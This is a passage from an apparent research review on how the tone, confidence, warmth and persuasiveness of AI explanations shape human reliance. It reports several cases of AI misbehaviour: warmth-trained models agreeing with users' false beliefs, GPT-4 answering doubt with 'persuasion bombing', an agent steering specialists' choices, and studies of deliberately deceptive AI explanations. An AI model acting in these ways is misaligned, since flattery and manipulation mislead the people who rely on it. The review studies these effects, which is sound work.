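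The null results also don't show that tone is harmless. The film advertisements barely changed people's ratings even in their neutral form, so there was little effect for a different tone to alter. In the reoffending task, Okoso and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which was enough to detect a moderate effect but not a small one, and some groups had only 35 to 45. The task also measured how much people changed their estimates but not in which direction, so a tone that moved people towards the AI's score would have looked the same as one that moved them away from it. The researchers chose defendants whose AI score matched the score from COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring tool, but didn't compare people's estimates with what the defendants went on to do, so the results can't show whether tone made the estimates more or less accurate.

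Another problem is that the neutral version always came first. The groups that saw it twice control for repetition. But everyone else had just read the same reasons in a neutral tone, so they were reacting to an assistant that had suddenly become funny or formal. An assistant that had joked from the start might have had a different effect. Nineteen participants said that sudden or inconsistent changes of tone could confuse users.

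Okoso and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to vary tone alone, because some differ in content too, although the researchers say it stayed identical. The neutral argument for cancelling student debt is that it "can reduce" graduates' financial stress, while the authoritative version makes the stronger claim that it "will decisively reduce" it. The humorous explanation for a 51-year-old defendant describes him as "more into knitting than committing crimes", but knitting isn't in his profile. If people had agreed more with the authoritative version, it would have been unclear whether they were responding to its tone or to its stronger claim.

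#### Age, gender and individual reactions

Okoso and colleagues conclude that tone influenced older people more, but their evidence is limited. Age was significantly correlated with the effect of tone in only one of the three tasks, which involved films. In that task, older people's ratings tended to rise with formal advertisements ($r = 0.31$) and fall with romantic ones ($r = -0.31$). Correlations of that size mean that age accounts for about a tenth of the variation. They also show that older people liked different tones, which doesn't necessarily mean that tone influenced them more.

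Gender made a difference in the film and reoffending tasks but not on contested topics. Men tended to raise their film ratings after the romantic advertisements, while women tended to lower theirs. Women also changed their risk estimates more than men did after authoritative explanations. These were the most visible patterns behind two significant overall tests, but neither was significant by itself, so they are best treated as hypotheses for a larger study to test.

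Participants' comments may explain why the average effects were so weak. In the reoffending task, one person found the casual tone more human and trustworthy, while another said that it "lacked persuasion". One reader called the authoritative version "persuasive and logical", but another thought its extreme language made it seem less accurate. If half the readers like a tone and half dislike it, the average change will be close to zero even though the tone affected nearly everyone. Palmeira and Heath's finding that reflective people react differently to confident advisors is consistent with this explanation.

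Of the 135 people in that task who noticed the change of tone and gave a relevant answer, 55 said it had affected their decisions and 59 said it hadn't. People are often wrong about what influenced them, so these numbers are a poor measure of the actual effect. The comments are better evidence of what people would accept. Across the three tasks, the most common concern, raised by 61 participants, was that an AI could adjust its tone to manipulate or bias people. Another 39 hoped that a change of tone would make information clearer, and 16 wanted to choose the tone themselves.

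### Hedges and stated confidence

Hedges should affect reliance more directly than jokes or formality do, because they indicate how far to trust an answer. In an early experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some of the engine's answers had a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but...") and others an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but..."). First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Participants' own answers also became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these weren't statistically significant.

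This doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better, since one effect can reach significance and another miss it by chance. But they might, because "It's not clear" could mean that doctors disagree, which is no reason to doubt this system, whereas "I'm not sure" can only refer to the system's own answer. If readers take them that way, the two hedges differ in content as well as tone.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people who used the AI did worse overall than those who worked without it, even when it hedged. Participants could also search the web, which reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but not enough to make up the difference.

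A hedge that works in English may not work in another language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a test of bilingual people in English and in a second language. The test drew its questions from a set of 60 very hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and then decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Few people would have known the answer, so they had to decide almost entirely from those opening words.

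The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" so routinely that a reader has reason to discount them. Language models have picked up the habit. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to say how sure it was, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak ones, a much larger share than in English. One might expect this to make Japanese speakers safer, but because they discounted the hedges, the extra caution gave them no overall protection. A company therefore can't assume that a warning it has tested in English will have the same force once translated. (Whether the hedges match the model's accuracy is a separate problem. In this study, about 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong.)

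Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on a plain answer, with no expression of certainty, even more than on one that says it is certain. Plain wording is therefore already persuasive, and may be the most persuasive option, which matters for every experiment that uses a neutral version as its baseline. Perhaps "I'm certain it's Tarawa" reminds readers that the answer could be wrong, while "Tarawa" reads like a line from an encyclopedia. A provider who removes every expression of confidence to sound neutral may also increase overreliance.

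In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even if the recommendations were wrong. When it expressed low confidence, they tended to reject even accurate recommendations. In terms of the hundred-case table, higher stated confidence raises the follow rates for both right and wrong answers, and lower stated confidence reduces both. The experiment varied stated confidence levels, so its results may not carry over exactly to phrases like "I think".

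Fregosi and colleagues found that people rated the AI as more useful when it expressed high confidence and when its confidence matched its accuracy. The preference for high confidence gives developers a reason to remove hedges. Many developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and if raters prefer confident answers, the training will reward confidence even when the answers are wrong. Rathi and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the overconfidence they measured.

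### Length and speed

Readers also take a long answer as a sign that the system knows the subject. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, including when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is a serious problem for calibration because a chatbot can add a paragraph almost instantly, whereas a human expert who writes three paragraphs has spent some time on the question.

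The time an answer takes can also act as a signal. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people judge another agent's confidence from its behaviour. In the first, 113 people each watched two agents, described as "another person" and "a robot", decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Some saw the person first and others the robot. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both agents' choices and response times from the same human data, so the robot was exactly as fast and accurate as the person.

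Participants rated faster choices as more confident, and speed affected their ratings about a quarter more for the robot than for the person. They also rated the robot as more confident overall (54 against 46 on average), even though the two agents performed identically. The robot again got higher confidence ratings when the agents compared the populations of two countries, but not when they identified emotions from faces. This fits the machine heuristic, which predicts people trust machines most on tasks that resemble measurement.

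Another of the experiments investigated the cause of this advantage. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. In the next phase, both were right 65% of the time, and participants no longer saw which choices were correct. They still thought the previously better algorithm was more confident. People apparently interpret a system's behaviour according to how good they already believe it is. A chatbot with a good reputation may therefore sound surer than an obscure one that gives the same answer in the same words.

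These experiments are only weak evidence about written explanations, because the agents gave no reasons and wrote no text. Colombatto and Fleming tested advice in one experiment and found that people changed their minds more often for an algorithm than for a person. But that experiment didn't include response speed, so these studies provide no direct evidence that people follow fast answers more often than slow ones. Speed would be a poor guide to which answers to follow, because a chatbot's speed depends partly on the length of its answer and on how busy the company's servers are.

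### Warm wording

Two experiments from 2026 by the same three researchers tested friendly wording, and their results seem to conflict. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered each question, getting three right and three wrong. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", added emotional words and emojis, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

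People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral ($p = 0.030$). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing (coefficient 0.72, $e^{0.72} \approx 2$). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance. But the coefficient for right answers, 0.66, was almost the same as for wrong answers and only just missed significance ($p = 0.057$). The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people somewhat more inclined to agree with any answer, as a peripheral cue should. In signal detection terms, it shifted their criterion but barely changed their sensitivity. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the researchers tested many effects and a $p$ of 0.03 is not rare among so many tests.

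Warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy, even though it led people to accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers. This is possible because each question had four options, and many of those who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer would have picked another wrong one. Warmth also did not change whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 participants consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did.

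In the second experiment, from *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), participants made judgements that had no right answer. The 407 participants read that an invented city planned to build a flood barrier and that experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. They approved or rejected the experts' budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again. Everyone got the same arguments, but half the assistants added praise, greetings and emojis. Half also tailored their explanations with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

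The plain assistant, neither warm nor tailored, was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points, and so did tailoring alone. An assistant that was both warm and tailored persuaded people about as well as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious, or that the emojis made the assistant seem less competent. They also think a personal analogy may seem more natural in a friendly reply than in a cold one. They didn't test these explanations.

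These results are fragile too. The researchers calculated that their sample could reliably detect effects of warmth or tailoring only if they were about a third larger than the ones it found. An effect below that threshold is more likely to be a fluke or an overestimate. The separate effects of warmth and tailoring also disappeared when the analysis controlled for the length and readability of the answers. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, yet tailoring by itself made the assistant less persuasive. Extra length may therefore help only when the extra words seem relevant to the question, unlike an analogy with the reader's hobby in an answer about a flood budget.

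Warmth had no detectable effect on people's trust in the assistant or on their decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had talked to. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. Warmth did affect people's confidence in the experts, so whether a study found an effect would have depended on whether it measured that confidence or the votes.

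The experiments' results may differ because people wanted different things from the chatbot. In the search task they wanted a fact, and a friendly manner may have made doubting the answer feel awkward or unnecessary. In the flood task the assistant was contradicting experts on public spending, so a compliment could look like a sales technique. This would also fit Okoso and colleagues' experiment on contested topics, where people were weighing an argument and humour made it less convincing. This explanation is only a guess, because no experiment has varied the task and the warmth together.

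Both experiments tested the effect of adding emojis and praise to a chatbot that people already found quite pleasant, not the difference between a warm manner and a cold one. Modern chatbots are friendly by default, and in the search experiment people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 for warmth on a seven-point scale, against 5.7 for the warm one.

### Training a model to be warm

In both experiments, the researchers changed how the chatbot presented its answers or arguments but kept their content the same. A company that wants a friendlier product may instead train the model to be warm, which can also change its answers.

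Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute first reported this problem in a July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. It includes the instructions they used to try to make a model's replies warmer without changing the content. The instructions were to show empathy, offer reassurance and write like a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail and adding as little text as possible.

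Training a model to sound warmer can also change the content of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), researchers trained five models to give warmer responses and tested them on tasks where mistakes could do harm. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and accuracy fell most when users expressed vulnerability. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that warm models were 40% more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. The announcement also calls the models "up to 30% less accurate", which is less precise than the paper's figure in percentage points. If a model's error rate rose by 30 points, from 10% to 40%, its accuracy would drop from 90% to 60%, a fall of a third.

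The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax. A warm model might instead begin by calling coughing "an interesting response" and continue as though the claim could be true, treating a factual question as an opinion to be handled gently. Tact and frankness often conflict in people too, and a model that has learned to write like a supportive friend may also have learned some of a friend's reluctance to contradict.

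This finding weakens the distinction between content and delivery, at least for developers. Someone reading a finished explanation can still separate the two by deleting the emojis and comparing the facts. But training a model to change its tone can also change its answers, so a developer who adjusts the tone has to test the answers again. The study measured the models' output, not people's decisions, so it doesn't show how many users would have believed the extra errors.

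The hundred-case example, in which people with plain explanations made 76 correct decisions, can give a rough idea of the combined effect. Suppose that warmth raises the odds of following right and wrong answers by as much as it did in the search experiment. If the system is still right 80% of the time, people make about 79 correct decisions, because most of the extra answers they accept are right. But if warmth training also reduces the system's accuracy to 65%, they make only about 72, and the number of wrong answers they follow rises from 8 to about 20. Some of the inputs are invented, but the example shows how a friendly style could look harmless in an experiment that keeps the answers fixed and still lead to worse decisions in a product.

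### What the experiments can measure

The main strength of all these experiments on readers is random assignment. If enough people see each version, a difference between the groups must come from the wording or from chance, not from people who prefer a chatty assistant choosing the chatty version. But the experiments often change several features of the wording at once. The "warm" version in the search experiment combined praise, emotional words, emojis and an offer of further help, so a designer can't tell from it whether the praise or the offer mattered.

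Participants also spent little time with the explanations. Okoso and colleagues expected their tasks to take 20 to 30 minutes, and half the participants in the flood experiment finished within about 12 minutes. People who use the same assistant every day may stop noticing "Great question", find it irritating or grow fond of it, so an effect measured at first use could shrink or grow over time. This is a particular concern for hedges, because readers who see "I think" in every answer may learn to ignore it, as Japanese speakers seem to do.

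Finally, participants' choices had very little effect on them, because they didn't have to watch the films, live behind the flood barrier or face the defendants' sentences. The strongest incentive was in the search experiment, which offered a bonus of ten pence a question. Low stakes could exaggerate the effect of tone, since the elaboration likelihood model predicts that people rely on surface cues when they don't care about the outcome. Low stakes could also hide that effect, as readers with nothing to lose have little need of reassurance. A worried patient might respond to a warm or confident explanation differently from a crowd worker answering trivia.

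## Experiments comparing persuasive with neutral explanations

An experiment on tone can show whether people agreed more or less with an AI system, but it can't show whether their judgements were right unless there is something to check them against. Designers of recommender systems (programs that suggest films, books or products) faced this problem long before chatbots. They solved it by asking people for their opinion again after they had tried the item.

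### The promotion test

In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation on the website MovieLens. Users said they were most likely to see the film when the explanation was a bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated it. The chart was clearly persuasive, but the users never reported back, so it is unknown whether it led anyone to a film they enjoyed.

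Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, added the missing report. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation, with the title and author hidden, and rated it again after trying it. Promotion is the difference between the two ratings:

$$\text{promotion} = r_{\text{explanation}} - r_{\text{tried}}.$$

In this invented example, readers with identical tastes rate four books from 1 to 5, and each reader gets a different kind of explanation. A positive number means the explanation oversold the book, and a negative number means it undersold it.

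| | After trying | From a bar chart | From keywords | From a vague summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Book 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Book 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Book 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average promotion | | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of error | | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The vague summary has the same average promotion as the keywords only because its errors cancel out. A reader who relied on it would choose books no better than at random. An average of zero therefore shows that an explanation doesn't push people in either direction overall, but not that it is useful. Testing usefulness requires another measure, such as the size of the errors or the correlation between the two ratings.

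In Bilgic and Mooney's experiment, the bar chart that had performed best in the earlier comparison made people substantially overrate books. Two other kinds of explanation did not. One listed words from the book's description that matched the reader's tastes, and the other listed the reader's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. The most persuasive explanation was thus the least informative of the three. However, the second rating was only a proxy for people's opinion of a book after reading it. Having volunteers read many books was impractical, so they read each book's full Amazon page instead, which is also meant to sell the book.

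Promotion also doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, give the example of a system that recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked James Bond films also liked it, but tells the user that the film's spy plot matches her tastes. If she enjoys the film exactly as much as she expected, promotion is zero, but she now has the wrong idea of how the system works. Maes and colleagues therefore want developers to measure whether the explanation is factually true, whether it is faithful, and how much it changes people's acceptance of recommendations.

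### A bare prediction against three explanations

Experiments with books measure success by the reader's later opinion. Predictions about other people's lives allow a stricter test, because the researchers already know what happened. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used such predictions to compare neutral explanations, persuasive explanations and no explanation.

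The experiment had 320 participants, recruited online. Half judged whether a student had passed or failed a secondary school course, and the other half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year (the inflation-adjusted equivalent of a $50,000 threshold from 1994). On each trial, participants saw a table of facts about the person, such as age, education and hours worked, along with a prediction from GPT-4o. For each task, one group saw no explanation of the prediction, and the other three saw one that appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Participants then chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and learned whether they were right. Each did this 20 times, after six practice trials.

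The researchers produced the three explanations by changing the last line of the prompt. For the neutral version, they only asked GPT-4o to explain its prediction. They asked for "a persuasive style" in the mildly persuasive version and "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" in the extreme one.

Marusich and colleagues predicted, in a preregistration, that more persuasion would make people rely on the AI more and answer less accurately, and would weaken the link between their confidence and their accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions ($F = 0.91$, $p = 0.44$), nor did the link between confidence and accuracy. Reliance did differ ($F = 3.15$, $p = 0.03$), but it did not rise steadily with persuasion.

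| Shown with the prediction | Reliance, compared with the prediction alone | People who were more accurate than the AI (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 24 |
| Neutral explanation | Higher ($p = 0.03$) | 25 |
| Mildly persuasive explanation | Possibly higher ($p < 0.09$) | 18 |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | No significant difference | 19 |

The neutral explanation was the only one that clearly increased reliance. This agrees with Rathi and colleagues, who found that plain answers are already persuasive, and it suggests that writing plainly won't prevent overreliance. The extreme version may have failed because people found it ridiculous. Participants were also shown the right answer after every trial, and Sah and colleagues found with human advisors that quick feedback makes people less willing to believe a confident source that keeps making mistakes.

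Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. In all conditions, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But when explanations increased reliance, they increased it at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, so people with explanations seemed worse at telling the two apart. The researchers showed this in a graph but didn't test it statistically, so it is only a plausible pattern. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations ($p = 0.03$), even though the clock started only when the whole text was on the screen. Their times varied a lot. Fewer people outperformed the AI in the two persuasive conditions, but the difference was not significant.

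#### How neutral was the neutral version?

The experiment does not isolate the effect of delivery, as Marusich and colleagues acknowledge, because the extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language. One describes a 28-year-old executive who wields her degree "like a sword of triumph". Another ends by calling any doubt about a student's success "a baseless attack". If people had followed these explanations more often, the researchers could not have separated the effect of vivid wording from that of fallacious argument.

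The content changed too. The mildly persuasive explanation for that student presents his parents' "only high school education" as an obstacle he has overcome, while the extreme one presents the same fact as a sign of "a family background that values education". Both explanations conclude that he will pass.

The neutral explanations are also one-sided. The executive works 28 hours a week, which is a reason to doubt that she earns over $108,000. The neutral text mentions this but discounts it by suggesting that executives often get bonuses and stock options. Its tone is neutral, but it presents all six of its considerations as support for the prediction, so it is biased by the standard of balance. The experiment therefore compares three kinds of one-sided explanation with no explanation, and no participant saw the best reason to think the AI was wrong.

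### What a null result on accuracy can rule out

Explanations changed reliance, but the experiment found no effect on accuracy. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect, so the result does not show that explanations do no harm or that they do no good.

Marusich and colleagues don't report a power analysis, which would show how large an effect their sample could reliably detect, but a rough estimate is possible. If people get about 70% of 20 questions right, luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With 80 people in each of two groups, the true difference would have to be about 4.5 points or more for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a significant one, and somewhat larger after correcting for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that explanations like these raise or lower accuracy by,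 say, eight points, but provides little evidence about whether they change it by two.

GPT-4o was right about 67% to 69% of the time on the students and 72% to 76% on incomes, so one should expect a change of about two points in people's accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time, following its right and wrong predictions 5 points more often adds only 2 points to accuracy ($0.7 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 5$), and detecting that would take more than 400 people per group. The same increase would add nothing if the AI were right half the time, and 4.5 points if it were right 95% of the time.

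People can also be equally accurate with two explanations but catch fewer of the system's errors with one of them, as at the break-even point in the hundred-case example. To detect this, researchers have to include enough wrong answers to measure how often people follow them, and ideally repeat the test with systems of different accuracy.

Many decisions can't be scored for accuracy. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI coding agent to help them analyse data and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods. A coin flip determined which method the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose that method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no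 influence. Because both methods were defensible, scoring accuracy would not have revealed this influence. Only 15% of the specialists mentioned the agent when they justified their choices afterwards.

### Do explanations improve decisions at all?

Bansal and colleagues (2021) had earlier reported a result similar to Marusich and colleagues' in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. People judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence didn't improve performance further, and it made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was correct. These explanations mostly highlighted influential words, so the pattern doesn't depend on fluent chatbots.

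Schemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, which Marusich and colleagues summarise as showing that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions achieve alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed a larger set of 106 experiments on people working with AI and similarly found that explanations made no significant difference to how well the people and AI performed together. Explanations can still help on particular tasks, even when they make little difference on average. In an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), visitors to an art festival made better decisions about which mushrooms were safe to pick when an AI explained its classifications.

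Explanations can also make people reject an AI's advice more often without helping them recognise when it is wrong. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which people read short biographies along with an AI's guess as to whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Some explanations showed that the AI had relied on words such as "he" or "she", and others on words such as "research". People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender, presumably because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

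### The MIT Solve experiment

In September 2026, a trade press article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reported a stronger claim, that AI recommendations improved people's decisions only when they came without an explanation. The claim comes from a field experiment led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington, which has appeared in several versions. The first was *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which had a more hopeful title than the later versions.

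The team worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Evaluators decided which of 48 real entries to a 2024 health equity competition should advance. One group worked alone, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the same recommendation with written reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the 228 participants were experts and the other 156 were community screeners, though Wright calls them all "experienced evaluators".

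The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. A working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) gives the increase as 19 percentage points, a considerably larger effect. The larger figure fits better with results from the 2026 version, as reported in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone. In those results, agreement with the AI was 54% among people working alone and about 75% in both AI groups. A 19% increase on 54% would give only 64%.

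If both AI groups agreed with GPT-4 about equally often, explanations can't have increased agreement much overall. Their effect seems to have been on rejections. According to Wright, evaluators who read reasons were particularly likely to follow a recommendation to reject, and so rejected more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. A written case against a proposal gives a busy screener a ready-made justification, and one serious flaw is enough to reject an idea that otherwise looks sound. A bank screening for fraud might welcome the same shift towards caution.

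The main result differs between the versions. In the 2025 conference paper, both groups given AI recommendations made better decisions than people working alone, and adding explanations to the recommendations neither helped nor hurt. In the 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones didn't. Both versions describe 228 evaluators and the same competition, so the difference presumably comes from the analysis. The newer finding is weak evidence that explanations do "more harm than good", because one result can reach significance and the other miss it by chance. Supporting that claim would require a direct comparison in which explained recommendations did worse than bare ones.

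"Better" here means closer to the judgement of four experts, since nobody yet knows which projects will succeed. Lane and colleagues report that people agreed more with the more persuasive narratives, but they didn't assign people to plain and persuasive versions of the same reasons. Some narratives may have seemed more persuasive because they were about entries with more obvious faults.

Another result from 2026 shrank in the same way. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) discusses a paper by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch, first titled "The Persuasion Paradox". People caught the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% of the time when it gave only a confidence figure. In August 2026, the researchers posted a revision in which the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.055$), and they dropped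 the word "persuasion" from the title. The gap is still large enough to take seriously, and a $p$ of 0.055 is no evidence that it is zero. But the researchers conclude in the revision that no single kind of support works for every task, which raises the question of what distinguishes the tasks where explanations help.

### The cost of checking

According to the best account so far, explanations help when they make it easier to check the AI's answer than to work it out from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues set out this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They treat overreliance as partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

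A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a person thinks the AI is right with probability $\hat{p}$, that a check would catch an error with probability $d$, that a wrong answer costs her $L$, and that checking takes effort worth $c$ to her. She will check if

$$(1-\hat{p})\,d\,L > c.$$

If a wrong answer loses a user a 50-pence bonus, a check catches 90% of errors, and she thinks the AI is wrong one time in five, then checking is worth 9 pence to her. She won't do it if it takes 15 pence worth of effort. An explanation that cuts the effort to 3 pence makes checking worthwhile. However, if the explanation also persuades her that the AI is wrong only one time in twenty, checking is worth just over 2 pence to her, and she will accept the answer without checking it, even though checking has become easier.

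Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by asking participants to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. A drawn path to the exit is an ideal explanation because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. When the mazes were harder, people used the explanations and overrelied on the AI less than when they saw only its prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied on the AI more. A bigger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) concludes that an explanation has to be simpler than the task for people to engage with it.

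*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves the decisions people make with an AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. It adds that most explanations don't, because they describe what the AI paid attention to. For example, knowing that a model relied on the word "excellent" doesn't let a person verify that a review is positive.

Whether readers can check a claim accounts for much of the conflicting evidence. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the explanations repeated facts from a table that participants could already see, and added generalisations such as that executives tend to be well paid. Participants could not work out from this whether the particular executive earned $108,000. Lane and colleagues' evaluators faced proposals whose merits even experts can only estimate. When readers have nothing to verify, they can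 respond only to how convincing the text is. The recipient of the fake email, by contrast, can compare the sender's address with the one on her bank statement, though an authoritative tone might stop her from doing so.

Later experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) support the part of the account that concerns incentives. The 3,132 participants faced difficult questions that they could decline to answer, and some had access to AI advice that was always wrong. Those with AI almost never declined, and they were correct about a third as often as people without it. When the researchers added financial rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, participants sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. The experiments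 did not vary the AI's explanations, so they support only this part of the account.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests a different kind of explanation, which compares the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made, so she can see which step in her own reasoning to re-examine. The paper found that these explanations can improve people's own skill at the task, which most of the other experiments didn't measure.

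The account depends on people judging the value of an explanation sensibly, and some evidence suggests they don't. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. In a secondary experiment, explanations complemented what participants already knew and made their decisions more accurate, yet participants undervalued them. In the main experiment, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations, apparently because these might reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. People may therefore skip an easy and useful check because they would rather not know the result.

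MIT Sloan reports a study of 72 consultants at BCG who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned its answers, GPT-4 tended to respond with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". Asking a chatbot whether it is sure takes little effort, but unless the reply points to something the user can verify elsewhere, it only gives her a second explanation to evaluate.

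## Experiments with explanations of wrong answers

Researchers who test a real AI system can study only the mistakes it makes, and there may be too few of them. Some researchers therefore choose the wrong answers themselves and have a language model argue for each one. They can then measure how much more likely readers are to accept a false answer when it comes with a fluent explanation, and whether readers trust that explanation less than one for a true answer.

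In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of wrong answers to 500 common-sense questions. For each question, they picked a wrong answer that was only slightly worse than the official one. For the question of what the government sometimes has too much of, for example, the official answer was "control" and the wrong answer was "trouble". People rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation of it. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's and ChatGPT's raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10.

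GPT-4's lead may not be real, because the averages for the three chatbots already ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 before anyone had read an explanation. That is a wider gap than any of the explanations produced, and GPT-4's answers had the most room to rise. The experiment also included no explanations of right answers, so it can't show whether people find explanations of wrong answers less convincing.

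### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared false explanations with honest ones and with no explanation. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then told them whether each headline was true or false, and they could change their rating. The AI was wrong roughly half the time. About half the participants saw only the true-or-false label, and the others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For example, the AI wrongly confirmed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of contraception and abortion, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and gave details of a nationwide bus tour.

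An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports larger totals of 1,192 people and 23,840 judgements. About half of those people judged trivia instead of headlines, and the effects below come only from the headlines. Leaving out the trivia may be an advantage, because this version's example of a true trivia statement is that a plane's black box is black. Black boxes are bright orange, but it labels an explanation that says so as deceptive.

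| Change in belief, in points on the 1–5 scale | False headlines | True headlines |
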